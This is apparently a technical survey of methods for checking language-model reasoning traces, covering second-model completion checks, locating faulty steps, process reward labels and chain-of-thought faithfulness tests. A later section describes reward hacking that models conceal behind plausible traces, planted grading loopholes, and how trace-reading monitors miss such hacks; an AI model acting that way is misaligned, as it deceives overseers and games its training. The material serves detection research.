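Suppose a generator is right on 70% of four-option questions. When it is right, a second model working alone gives the same answer 85% of the time (r_C). When it is wrong, the second model is also wrong 60% of the time. If the second model chose among the wrong options at random, it would match the generator's wrong answer a third of those times, so r_W would be 20%. If it matched at the HELM rate of 60%, r_W would be 36%. Suppose the generator's prefix then raises r_C to 97% and r_W to 70%. Those two figures are invented, but the calculation is easy to repeat with others.

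| What the second model receives | r_C | r_W | Chance the answer is right after a match | Chance after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question, with unrelated mistakes | 85% | 20% | 91% | 30% |
| The question, with shared mistakes | 85% | 36% | 85% | 35% |
| The question and the prefix | 97% | 70% | 76% | 19% |

In this example, the second model agrees more often when it sees the prefix, but a match becomes weaker evidence that the answer is correct. The chance that a matching answer is right falls from 85% to 76%, only slightly above the tester's initial estimate of 70%. A mismatch becomes stronger evidence that the answer is wrong, because the second model rarely departs from a right answer once it has the prefix. A tester who only wants to know whether the answer is right may therefore learn more from a match if the second model never sees the trace.

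Using a second model's answers as an answer key also distorts comparisons between generators. Kim and colleagues marked an answer correct whenever it matched a chosen judge model's answer. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong whenever the judge was wrong.

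*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes using the second model to score an answer instead of producing one. The second model is given the question and the first model's answer, and the tester calculates how improbable the answer's tokens are under the second model. This takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text. But it wouldn't avoid shared mistakes, because a second model prone to the same error would probably assign the wrong answer a high probability too.

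### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured r_C and r_W with a different model as the completer. Lu et al. and Cheng et al. scored their second models mainly on correct answers. r_W can't be calculated from those scores because they count all wrong answers the same.

*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) comes closest to measuring r_W. It generates reasoning that could explain a student's wrong answer, hides the final answer, and has a model continue. The score is how often the model reaches the student's answer, with separate counts for right answers and other wrong ones. The model is instructed to follow the student's logic and not to correct the mistake, so the score is probably higher than r_W would be in an ordinary completion check.

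A tester can measure both rates for a particular pair of models with problems that have known answers:

1. Collect several traces from the generator for each problem, and keep the problems with both right and wrong final answers.
2. Cut every trace at the same point and have the second model continue.
3. For the traces with right answers, count how often the second model reaches the generator's answer. This gives r_C.
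4. For the traces with wrong answers, count how often it reaches the same wrong answer. This gives r_W.
5. Repeat the comparison with no prefix, to see how much of each rate comes from the second model's own knowledge and mistakes.

The tester should calculate the rates within each problem before averaging across problems. Otherwise, most of the right traces would come from easy problems and most of the wrong ones from hard problems, so r_C could look higher simply because the second model also does better on easy problems.

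The number of wrong traces will often be the limiting factor. A hundred wrong traces, each from a different problem, are enough to distinguish an r_W of 30% from 60%, but not from 35%.

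## Finding the step where a trace goes wrong

A single completion check tests one prefix of a trace. Repeating the check at successive cut points shows how the completions change as the prefix gets longer, and a sudden change can lead the tester to a faulty step.

### A six-step example

A shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens at €2 a box. It throws away 15 faulty pens and sells the rest in packs of 9 for €4 a pack. How much profit does it make? The correct answer is €12 (€36 in sales minus €24 for the boxes), but the generator in this invented example gets €20:

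1. 12 × 8 = 96 pens.
2. The shop might get a refund for the faulty pens. Each pen cost €0.25, so the refund would be 15 × €0.25 = €3.75.
3. The question doesn't mention a refund, so ignore it. 96 − 15 = 81 good pens, which make 9 packs.
4. 9 × €4 = €36 in sales.
5. The boxes cost 8 × €2 = €16.
6. €36 − €16 = €20 profit.

The completer finishes the problem 20 times from the question alone and 20 times after each step.

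| Cut after | Correct (€12) | Change in points | Agrees with the generator (€20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 70% | – | 5% |
| Step 1 | 75% | +5 | 5% |
| Step 2 | 40% | −35 | 0% |
| Step 3 | 85% | +45 | 5% |
| Step 4 | 90% | +5 | 5% |
| Step 5 | 5% | −85 | 90% |
| Step 6 | 0% | −5 | 100% |

The share of correct completions drops sharply at steps 2 and 5, but only step 5 is wrong. After step 2, many completions add the refund and end at €15.75. The generator abandons that idea in step 3 and the share recovers, so step 2 was a harmless detour. In step 5, the generator multiplies by the number of pens in a box instead of the number of boxes. Nearly every completion carries that mistake forward, and the share never recovers.

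Agreement jumps from 5% to 90% at the mistake, so a tester who expected it to fall at a faulty step would miss the error. But a jump doesn't prove that a step is wrong, because a good step in a correct trace also makes agreement jump.

Without an answer key, the tester can still see that the most common answer switches from €12 to €20 at step 5. Step 5 either corrected a mistake the completer had been making or introduced a new one, so the tester should read it either way.

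### The potential of a prefix

Bachmann and colleagues define the potential of a prefix as the chance that a completion from it is correct:

potential(prefix) = P(correct final answer | question, prefix)

Researchers estimate the potential of a partial trace by having the model that wrote it finish it many times. If the potential rises over part of a trace, that part did something the model often fails to do. If the potential stays level, the model could reliably have written that part again. The part may still be necessary, as with a long multiplication that the model always gets right.

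Measuring potential requires knowing the correct answer, while measuring agreement requires only the generator's answer. The two measures are identical when the generator is right but can move in opposite directions when it is wrong, as they do at step 5.

The shape of an agreement curve doesn't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the examples that Bachmann and colleagues plotted, the curves for right and wrong answers looked similar, and the models sometimes settled on a wrong answer early.

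### Why correct traces improve on average

Bachmann and colleagues prove that, among traces that end in the correct answer, the average potential never falls from one token to the next.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem. Its next step is equally likely to be A, after which it succeeds 80% of the time, or B, after which it succeeds 20% of the time. The average potential across all traces is still 50% after the step. But 80% of the successful traces go through A, so their average potential is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The average for failed traces is 32%.

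More generally, if p is the potential before a step and p′ the potential after it:

E[p′ | success] = E[p′²] / p = p + Var(p′) / p

The variance can't be negative, so the average for successful traces can't fall.

This argument holds whether or not the answer is correct. Among traces that end in a particular wrong answer, the chance of reaching that answer also rises on average as the trace proceeds, so agreement normally rises in bad traces as well as good ones.

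The argument requires the same model to write and complete the trace. A second model may be unable to use a good step, so its success rate could fall on average even when the first model's would rise.

### How irregular single traces are

Individual curves can be much rougher than the average. Bachmann and colleagues had six models write 128 traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. They kept the correct traces from problems that the model didn't always solve, divided each trace into 20 parts, and counted four features:

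- **Near-steady rise:** the potential never falls by more than 10 points from one part to the next.
- **Tangent:** the potential drops by at least 30 points, possibly over several parts.
- **Insight:** the potential rises by at least 40 points from one part to the next, excluding the end of the trace.
- **Late spike:** the potential is still below 5% just before the end.

| Model | Near-steady rise | Tangent | Insight | Late spike |
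|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 9.5% | 62% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 33% | 46% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 15% | 41% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 18% | 36% | 0% |

Fewer than half of the traces rose steadily, though all of them ended in the right answer. Some of the smaller dips are probably noise. If the true potential stays at 50%, two neighbouring estimates, each from 128 completions, will show a fall of more than 10 points about 6% of the time, and each trace has 19 such pairs. Noise is very unlikely to explain the 30-point drops.

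Bachmann and colleagues suggest that reasoning models go on more tangents because they often discard a good answer and explore alternatives. The AIME results don't clearly support this, since Qwen3-32B had fewer tangents than either Llama model. The pattern is clearer on MATH-500, an easier set of problems, where 35% to 40% of the reasoning models' traces had tangents, compared with 11% to 23% of the other models' traces.

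A tangent doesn't have to contain a false statement. In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B tried a standard inequality that was valid but gave too loose a bound to solve the problem. The potential fell sharply, then recovered when the model identified a symmetry and found the root of an equation.

Large rises can also be misleading. In another trace, setting up and solving most of a system of equations barely changed the potential, while substituting the result into an earlier equation raised it a lot. The curve shows which steps are difficult for the model, and a person may find those steps trivial.

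Bachmann and colleagues attribute late spikes almost entirely to guessing. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B produced a long stretch of reasoning that didn't raise the potential, then gave the correct answer, 80, along with a statement that its reasoning didn't support that number. A completion check can expose a guess like this because agreement stays low until the answer appears. A difficult final calculation could produce the same pattern, so the tester still needs to read the end of the trace.

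### Drops that last

For a trace that ends in a wrong answer, the most informative drop in success rate is one that never reverses. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, looked for such drops in failed Qwen3-4B traces on AIME 2026. They took ten equally spaced prefixes from each trace and had the model continue each one 16 times. In the traces they plotted, the success rate was high for the early prefixes, then fell sharply and stayed low.

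These examples show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is. Each estimate is also rough because it comes from sixteen completions. If the true rate stays at 50%, the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of about 18 points, so a single 25-point fall could easily be chance.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) separate lasting drops from temporary ones by taking, for each cut, the highest success rate at that cut or any later one. They call this the best reachable value. In the six-step example, the rate after step 2 is 40%, but the best reachable value is still 90% because the rate returns to 90% after step 4. At step 5, the best reachable value falls to 5%.

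They treat a failed trace as unrecoverable once this value is 10% or less, which gives three kinds of failure:

- In a **capability gap**, the value is 10% or less from the start.
- In a **near miss**, it stays above 10% throughout, so another attempt could succeed from any tested prefix.
- In the remaining traces, it falls to 10% or less partway through, and the step where this happens is the one to inspect.

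Subhnil and colleagues applied the rule to wrong answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems. Capability gaps were the most common failure for both models and accounted for more than half of the failed traces. A drop in the success rate can't locate the error in those traces, because the rate was never high enough to fall.

Even when a trace did become unrecoverable partway through, the best reachable value was usually already low just before the critical step, and that step took it below the threshold. The sharp fall in the pen example is therefore unusual.

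The step with the lowest success rate rarely matched the step where the trace became unrecoverable, because small samples often contain no successes by chance. If the true success rate is 20%, eight completions will all fail about 17% of the time.

The rule works only on a finished trace with a known answer, and generating the completions takes a lot of compute. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether small classifiers that read a model's internal activations could find the critical step with less compute. No single classifier did better than a baseline that uses the length of the trace to predict a late step.

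### Early errors and late failures

A trace can contain an error long before it becomes unrecoverable, which helps explain why studies seem to disagree about where reasoning fails.

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, took one right and one wrong solution to each of 500 problems and sampled 32 completions from successive points in each solution. Continuing from the first four tokens, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct succeeded 85.7% of the time from the right solutions and 86.1% from the wrong ones. The rates stayed close for the first 16 tokens, then diverged. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate from right solutions rose from 54.2% at the start to 96.2% by token 512, while the rate from wrong solutions fell substantially.

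Ji and colleagues conclude that errors mostly happen later in a solution. However, the first 16 tokens often just restate the question or set up the problem, so they contain little that could be wrong. The result is a good reason not to cut a trace that early, but it doesn't show where errors occur in the main reasoning.

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that more than 85% of first errors came in the first 30% of the trace. They studied a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition problems, using a judge model with human checks to mark each invalid segment. But when Subhnil and colleagues looked at traces that became unrecoverable partway through, the critical step usually came late. The two studies used different models and also looked for different events, since a model can make a mistake early and still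 have a chance of correcting it much later.

Zhu and colleagues also sampled new continuations from the last valid segment before each error. In just over 20% of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. In the rest, none did, even though the judge had found no error in the prefix. For those traces, the share of correct completions would probably have been near zero already, so it couldn't have dropped at the error.

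Some failed traces have no correct prefix to keep. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 failed traces and found a false equation in only 32.9% of them. In about half of those, the false equation came at the first step, so at most 16% of the failures had a correct prefix before a false equation. This count misses errors such as a misread question, which can make a trace wrong without making any equation false.

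*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that an error can also become visible only later. If the generator writes 96 − 15 = 82, the mistake may not be obvious until 82 pens fail to divide into packs of 9. If the completer corrects the subtraction but not its consequences, the drop will appear after the step with the mistake, so the tester should also read the steps before the drop.

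### Recovering a failed trace

The prefix before a lasting drop may be worth keeping. Jeon and colleagues trained a small network to choose where to cut a failed trace, then had the original model write a new ending. Average accuracy across four models and six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 55.3%.

Besides choosing where to cut the trace, the final method added a new user message, "Resolve this concisely". Adding "wait" or an instruction inside the model's own reasoning barely changed its success rate, but putting the same text in a new user message raised it substantially. The original length limit still applied, so some of the gain may have come from helping the model finish within it.

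The format could also affect a completion check. If a completer departs more readily from a prefix in a user message, it will repair more errors, and the drop at a faulty step will be smaller.

### Turning completions into training labels

Researchers have used the same method on a large scale to train process reward models. People can label the steps of a solution by hand, but this is slow and expensive. In 2023, *Math-Shepherd* replaced the human labels with eight completions per step from a model called LLemma-7B. It offered two ways to turn the results into a label:

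- A **hard label** is 1 if any completion reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise.
- A **soft label** is the share of completions that reach it.

If two of eight completions succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25.

*Math-Shepherd* checked its labels against 160 hand-marked steps from grade-school problems. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four completions per step, 86% of the hard labels were correct. More completions made the hard labels less accurate but brought the soft labels closer to the human ones.

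A formula in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) explains the problem with hard labels. If each completion has a probability r of reaching the correct answer, the chance that at least one of N completions does so is:

1 − (1 − r)^N

If a completer repairs a faulty step 5% of the time, the step has a 19% chance of getting a positive hard label with four completions, 34% with eight and 56% with 16. The same paper finds that positive labels based on only a few successes are the least reliable.

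### Scoring the change at each step

A high success rate after a step may reflect good work earlier in the trace. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore score each step by how much it changes the success rate:

progress = success rate after the step − success rate before it

They call a model that predicts this score a process advantage verifier. The completions come from a "prover", which is usually a different model from the one that wrote the steps. As with completers, a prover that is too strong or too weak can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

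Suppose a step raises a model's success rate from 20% to 40%. A stronger prover could sample several solutions and succeed if any is correct. With four solutions, the step raises the prover's success rate from 59% to 87%, so it looks more useful. With 32 solutions, the rate is above 99.9% both before and after the step, so the step appears to contribute almost nothing.

Their experiments agree with this. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model searched for solutions, a prover that drew four solutions gave better results than provers that drew two or 32. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 27-billion one.

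These results measure how well the scores guide a search for the right answer. Setlur and colleagues reward progress instead of correctness because a model may need to write a trivial or even incorrect step on the way to a solution. In the pen example, step 3 would score +45 points, mostly for undoing the detour in step 2.

### How reliable completion-based labels are

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that completions measure something other than whether a step is correct. A step is correct or incorrect when the model writes it, but its completion-based label depends on what another model does next.

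The Qwen researchers trained process reward models on labels from completions, a judge model and people, then tested them on ProcessBench, where people had marked the errors. The F1 scores below combine how often a model finds the first error in a faulty solution with how often it reports no error in a sound one. The problem sets are listed roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Source of labels | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
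|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Completions gave the best results on grade-school problems and by far the worst on the two olympiad-level sets. Human labels gave the best average with less than a third as much data.

The weakness was greatest when a solution contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer. A model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in 3.8% of these cases on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels. Labels of this kind almost always miss an error that doesn't stop the completer from reaching the right answer.

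Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions for which the completions and the judge agreed on where the error was. This removed about 60% of the data, but the resulting model did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels.

These scores assess models trained on the labels, so they are only indirect evidence about the labels. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels directly with human judgements on competition mathematics. Labels from seven Qwen completers were correct only 61.0% to 66.5% of the time. A larger completer didn't help. The 32-billion-parameter model's labels were correct 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.

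To reduce the effect of repairs, Xie and colleagues had a judge read the successful completions and discount any that explicitly corrected the step under test. This raised accuracy for all seven completers, in the best case from 61.0% to 71.0%. The judge can't help when the completer fails after a correct step, because a failed completion doesn't show whether the step caused the failure.

Completion-based labels are often close to the error even when they miss the exact step. Ding and colleagues found that when completers placed an error too late on problems they usually solved, they were more often slightly late than very late. Their training method therefore treats the labels on the two steps before a flagged error as uncertain.

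### Locating a fault in practice

The experiments suggest a procedure for searching a single trace:

1. Run the completer on the question alone. If it almost never succeeds, a curve of correct answers won't help, because there is no room for a drop.
2. Cut the trace at about ten points and draw 20 completions from each. Record every final answer, not just whether it matches.
3. With a known answer, look for the point where the best reachable value falls. Without one, look for a lasting switch in the most common answer.
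4. Add cuts around that point until only one or two steps separate them, and draw more completions there.
5. Read the suspect step and at least the two before it.
6. Correct the suspected mistake, remove everything after it, and run the completer again. In the pen example, changing step 5 to 12 × €2 = €24 should bring most completions back to €12.

If the answers don't change after the correction, the trace may contain another fault, or the completer may be making the same mistake itself. The tester can tell which by running the completer on a prefix that a person has checked line by line.

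## Judging whether the trace is faithful

A completer can help find a faulty step because the fault is in the text. Whether a trace is faithful also depends on how the generator reached its answer, which is outside the text.

A score that depends only on the completer's answers cannot distinguish a faithful trace from an unfaithful one with the same wording and final answer. Suppose one generator works out the problem as it writes, while another copies the answer from a note in its prompt and then writes the same steps leading to it. The completer gets the same question and prefix in both cases, so it is equally likely to reach the answer, and agreement and lift can differ only through sampling noise.

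In each example below, the generator's answer is right and the second model rarely solves the problem alone.

| Result of the check | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The generator works through the steps it writes, and they produce the answer. | The generator copies the answer from a note, then writes a valid derivation that doesn't mention the note. |
| Fail | The generator sees that a theorem applies and writes one line naming it. The account is true but too brief for the second model to use. | The generator copies the answer and writes only that checking each case gives the result. |

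Passing the check would still be indirect evidence of faithfulness if unfaithful traces were usually harder to complete. That may be true of weak generators, but a capable one can often write a valid derivation of an answer it already has. To find out what caused an answer, the tester usually has to change the generator's input and see how the output changes.

### Early answering

The early answering test does this by cutting a model's own trace short and making the model answer at once. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran it on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with eight multiple-choice benchmarks, drawing 100 traces per question. They cut each trace after every sentence, starting with no trace, and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as with the full trace.

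If the answer stops changing early, the remaining sentences may be post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes to support an answer it has already settled on. The summary score is the area over the curve (AOC):

AOC = the average of 1 − A(t) over the length of the trace

Here A(t) is agreement with the model's own full-trace answer. An AOC of 0 means cutting the trace never changed the answer. Higher values mean the answer depended more on the written steps.

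| Test | AOC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
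| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tests. Changing the answer didn't always improve it. LogiQA had the second-highest AOC, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one point.

When Lanham and colleagues added a mistake to the trace instead of cutting it short, the tests ranked in almost the same order. They also replaced traces with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come merely from more tokens to compute with.

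A low AOC may only mean that the questions were easy. On ARC Easy, the model was already right 96% of the time without reasoning, so the trace had little room to change anything. Apart from TruthfulQA, the tests with higher accuracy without reasoning had lower AOCs.

The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* develops this objection. A model may work out an easy answer before it writes anything, so that the trace and the answer both reflect the same earlier thinking. The trace can then be accurate even though removing it wouldn't change the answer. An answer could also depend entirely on an unfaithful trace, if the trace states one reason for the answer while its wording encodes a different one.

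The post also objects to the planted-mistake test. Suppose the tester inserts the claim that everyone in France speaks Italian, then asks which language is most common in Paris. A model that answers "French" counts as unfaithful because it didn't follow the inserted text, but following it would mean giving a false answer when the model has the correct one.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc. They treat early answering as a way to rule out one kind of failure. Their numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because current reasoning models write far longer traces than the four sentences typical of their experiment.

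*Reasoning Theater* adds a second model to the test. At each cut, it forces the generator to answer and has the second model infer the generator's final answer from the text so far. It then compares how well the two predict that final answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the generator's forced answers predicted its final answer well above chance from the start, while the second model lagged behind. On GPQA-Diamond, which needs more multi-step reasoning, both started low and improved together.

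Comparing the two curves is more informative than looking at either alone. A gap between them means that the generator could already give an answer that was not yet evident from the text. The later steps may still be a sound explanation of that answer.

### Using early answers to detect reward hacking

A model in training is reward hacking when it earns a high reward without doing the intended task. Some hacks are obvious from the trace, but a model can also use a loophole and write a plausible solution that hides it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use early answers to look for hidden hacks, with a method called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). They assume that using a loophole takes less work than solving the problem, so a hacking model should be able to earn the reward from a short prefix of its trace.

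To test the method, they trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with deliberate loopholes.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the grading |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer comes before the question, disguised as a problem number | Any negative answer earns the reward |
| Coding | The prompt contains a solution and an instruction not to use it | Any program containing the word "else" earns the reward |

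The researchers could then label hacks without relying on the trace. For a loophole in the prompt, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed. For a loophole in the grading, they regraded the same answer with a correct grader.

TRACE cuts the generator's trace at several points and forces an answer at each. In mathematics, the model gives five answers per cut, and R(t) is their average reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the trace kept. With straight lines between the cuts, that is:

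score = the sum of (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ) × (R(tⱼ) + R(tⱼ₊₁)) / 2

If the trace is cut at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 give a score of 0.48. The maximum score for those cuts is 0.9, which a model gets by earning the full reward at every cut.

TRACE measures reward instead of agreement because a reward-hacking model may change its answer and still be rewarded. With the negative-number loophole, a model could answer −7 at one cut and −22 at the next. Agreement would be low, but both answers would be rewarded.

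The threshold is the average score of the model before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues assume that this model isn't hacking and that its score reflects normal effort on the easiest problems. If the trained model scores above the threshold on harder problems, they classify the response as a hack.

TRACE detected hacking better than monitors, which are separate models that read the whole trace and look for signs of hacking. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged. TRACE's F1 score was more than 65% higher than the 72-billion-parameter monitor's in mathematics and more than 30% higher than the 32-billion-parameter monitor's in coding.

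In one test with Qwen2.5-3B, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1 on mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 on mathematics in the more realistic case where only part of the training data had a loophole.

The monitor did badly on the negative-number loophole because some models wrote ordinary reasoning and added a minus sign only to the final answer. It did better when the hint needed several steps of calculation, because the model had to write those steps down. TRACE and a monitor may therefore catch different hacks.

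The method is less reliable when a model can guess the answer or solve the problem without writing anything. A model that learns to write needlessly long traces will score higher even if it isn't hacking. If the initial model already uses the loophole, the threshold will be too high.

Wang and colleagues also report that TRACE can uncover unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups, and it identified the disguised answers. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the prompt in their appendix had already told the model that hacking cases typically have hints at the start of the question.

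### Why early recovery can count for or against a trace

Early success counts in favour of a trace in a completion check but against it in TRACE, because different models are answering. In a completion check, a second model that succeeds early may have got what it needed from the prefix. TRACE tests the generator itself, which may succeed early by using something that isn't in the prefix, such as a hint in its prompt or a habit from training.

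Running both tests on the same prefixes narrows the possibilities, provided the second model doesn't receive the hint.

| | The second model succeeds early | The second model doesn't succeed early |
|---|---|---|
| The generator succeeds early | The problem is easy, or the prefix gives away the answer | The generator has a hidden answer, a loophole or more ability than the second model |
| The generator doesn't succeed early | The second model is more capable or already knows the answer | Both models need the later steps |

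The top-right case deserves investigation, but it isn't proof of a hack, because a strong generator will often reach the answer earlier in the trace than a weaker reader. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate some of these explanations. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct acted as a tutor and explained 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, with or without a private answer key. Shen and colleagues then cut the explanations short and made the same model answer from the same prefix, once with the key still visible and once with it removed.

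The percentages below are correct forced answers.

| Explanation written with | Key visible for the forced answer | No explanation | First 10% | Whole explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | No | 11.6% | 11.3% | 78.4% |
| The answer key | Yes | 99.8% | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| The answer key | No | 11.6% | 12.6% | 89.6% |

The model could answer almost every question before reading any of the explanation when the key was visible. Without the key, the first 10% of the same explanations were barely more useful than the question alone, so nearly all the early success had come from the prompt.

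The version without the key closely resembles a completion check with forced answers, except that the same model writes and completes the trace. It didn't rule out the key's influence. When Shen and colleagues supplied a key that was one higher than the correct answer, the tutor's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 61.3%. Of its 387 wrong responses, 272 ended with that number.

However, the tutor could solve most of these problems without a key, so many of the explanations it wrote with one may have been genuine derivations. The experiment shows that the hidden key can distort an early-answer score, but not how often a check on the text alone would miss a copied answer.

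The same controls can separate the main reasons for early success. These are the results a tester would expect from the generator:

| Reason for early success | Question alone | Original prompt, no trace | Prefix, with the hidden answer removed from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is easy | High | High | High |
| The prefix states the answer | Low | Low | High |
| The prompt contains the answer | Low | High | Low |

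A loophole in the grading needs a different control because the prompt may contain nothing to remove. The tester can regrade the early answers with a correct grader. Answers that passed because the problem was easy will still pass, but those that relied on the loophole will fail.

Removing a hint shows whether it made the answer available, but the generator could have had the hint and solved the problem without using it. Replacing the hint with a wrong answer is a better test of whether the generator relies on it. If the final answer changes to match and the trace never mentions the hint, the trace omits something that influenced the answer.

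### Measuring sufficiency with an external model

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* also uses a second model, but treats its result as only one part of a test of faithfulness. It requires three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace contains enough to determine the answer.
- **Completeness:** once a reader has the trace, the prompt adds little further information about the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the generator's answer.

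To measure sufficiency, an external model reads the whole trace and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The score is the entropy of those probabilities, or how uncertain the external model is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For a question with four options, entropy is 2 bits if every option is equally likely and about 0.24 bits if one has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each. Lower entropy means greater sufficiency.

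The score doesn't measure agreement, because the external model could be confident in a different answer from the generator's. It also conditions on the trace without the prompt, whereas a completer is given the question. A tester could get closer to a completion check by recording the probability that the external model assigns to the generator's answer.

To validate the measures, the study gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B GPQA questions with hints and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four judge models decided whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of these cases and the DeepSeek model in 54.3%.

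Entropy was lower for Qwen3-8B, as expected if its traces were more faithful. Measures of how sensitive the answer was to the trace and the prompt also ranked the models correctly. But one measure of necessity, which records how much the generator's answer probabilities change when its access to the trace is blocked, ranked them in reverse order.

This is limited support for using sufficiency as a sign of faithfulness, because it rests on one comparison between two models. The entropy may also be lower simply because a trace that acknowledges a hint often repeats the hinted answer, so the external model can read the answer there instead of inferring it from the reasoning.

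According to the study, sufficiency doesn't show whether the generator relied on its trace. Measuring necessity requires access to the generator, so a completion check can at best measure sufficiency, the first of the three properties.

### Comparing faithfulness scores with human labels

Even tests that use the generator can give misleading results. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared several automatic scores with human judgements from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of traces covering four models and four subjects. In the collection, 1,304 traces are labelled faithful or unfaithful. The main comparison used 633 traces from two of the models.

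The results are AUROC scores, so 0.5 is chance and anything lower means that the measure tends to rank traces the wrong way round.

| Signal | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini judging the full trace | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Effect of removing a step | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

Because 69% of the unfaithful traces ended in wrong answers, the correctness of the answer alone predicted unfaithfulness better than any of the algorithmic scores, though not as well as the judge. A method that detects errors can therefore appear to detect unfaithfulness.

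Under the step-removal score, a trace counts as more faithful if deleting its steps changes the probability of the answer. But traces with high scores were more often unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that depends closely on a made-up justification cannot.

A related score, which measures how much the model's answer probabilities change from one prefix to the next, was also inverted (AUROC 0.374). Traces with more stable answers were more often faithful, so early stability is poor evidence of unfaithfulness in general.

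Human labels are imperfect too, because people reading a trace can't see what caused the answer. But the step-removal result also held on traces where the researchers had used hints to establish what the answer depended on, so mistakes in the human labels can't fully explain it.

When Angdembay and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, none of the algorithmic scores was detectably better than chance. They didn't test completion by a second model, but its score could have the same problem, because that model usually reaches right answers more easily. Researchers testing whether passes predict faithfulness could therefore mistake accuracy for faithfulness unless they compare faithful and unfaithful traces separately for right and wrong answers.

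### When the generator settles on an answer

A generator can also settle on an answer before or after it writes the answer down. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured this in nine models on seven reasoning tests. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They counted a model as committed when it gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3.

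At each step, they compared this internal signal with whether the trace had already stated the correct answer. Their alignment score is the share of steps on which the two match. If the generator in the pen example is committed to €36 from the first step but writes it only in the fourth, the two match only on the fourth of the four steps, so alignment is 25%.

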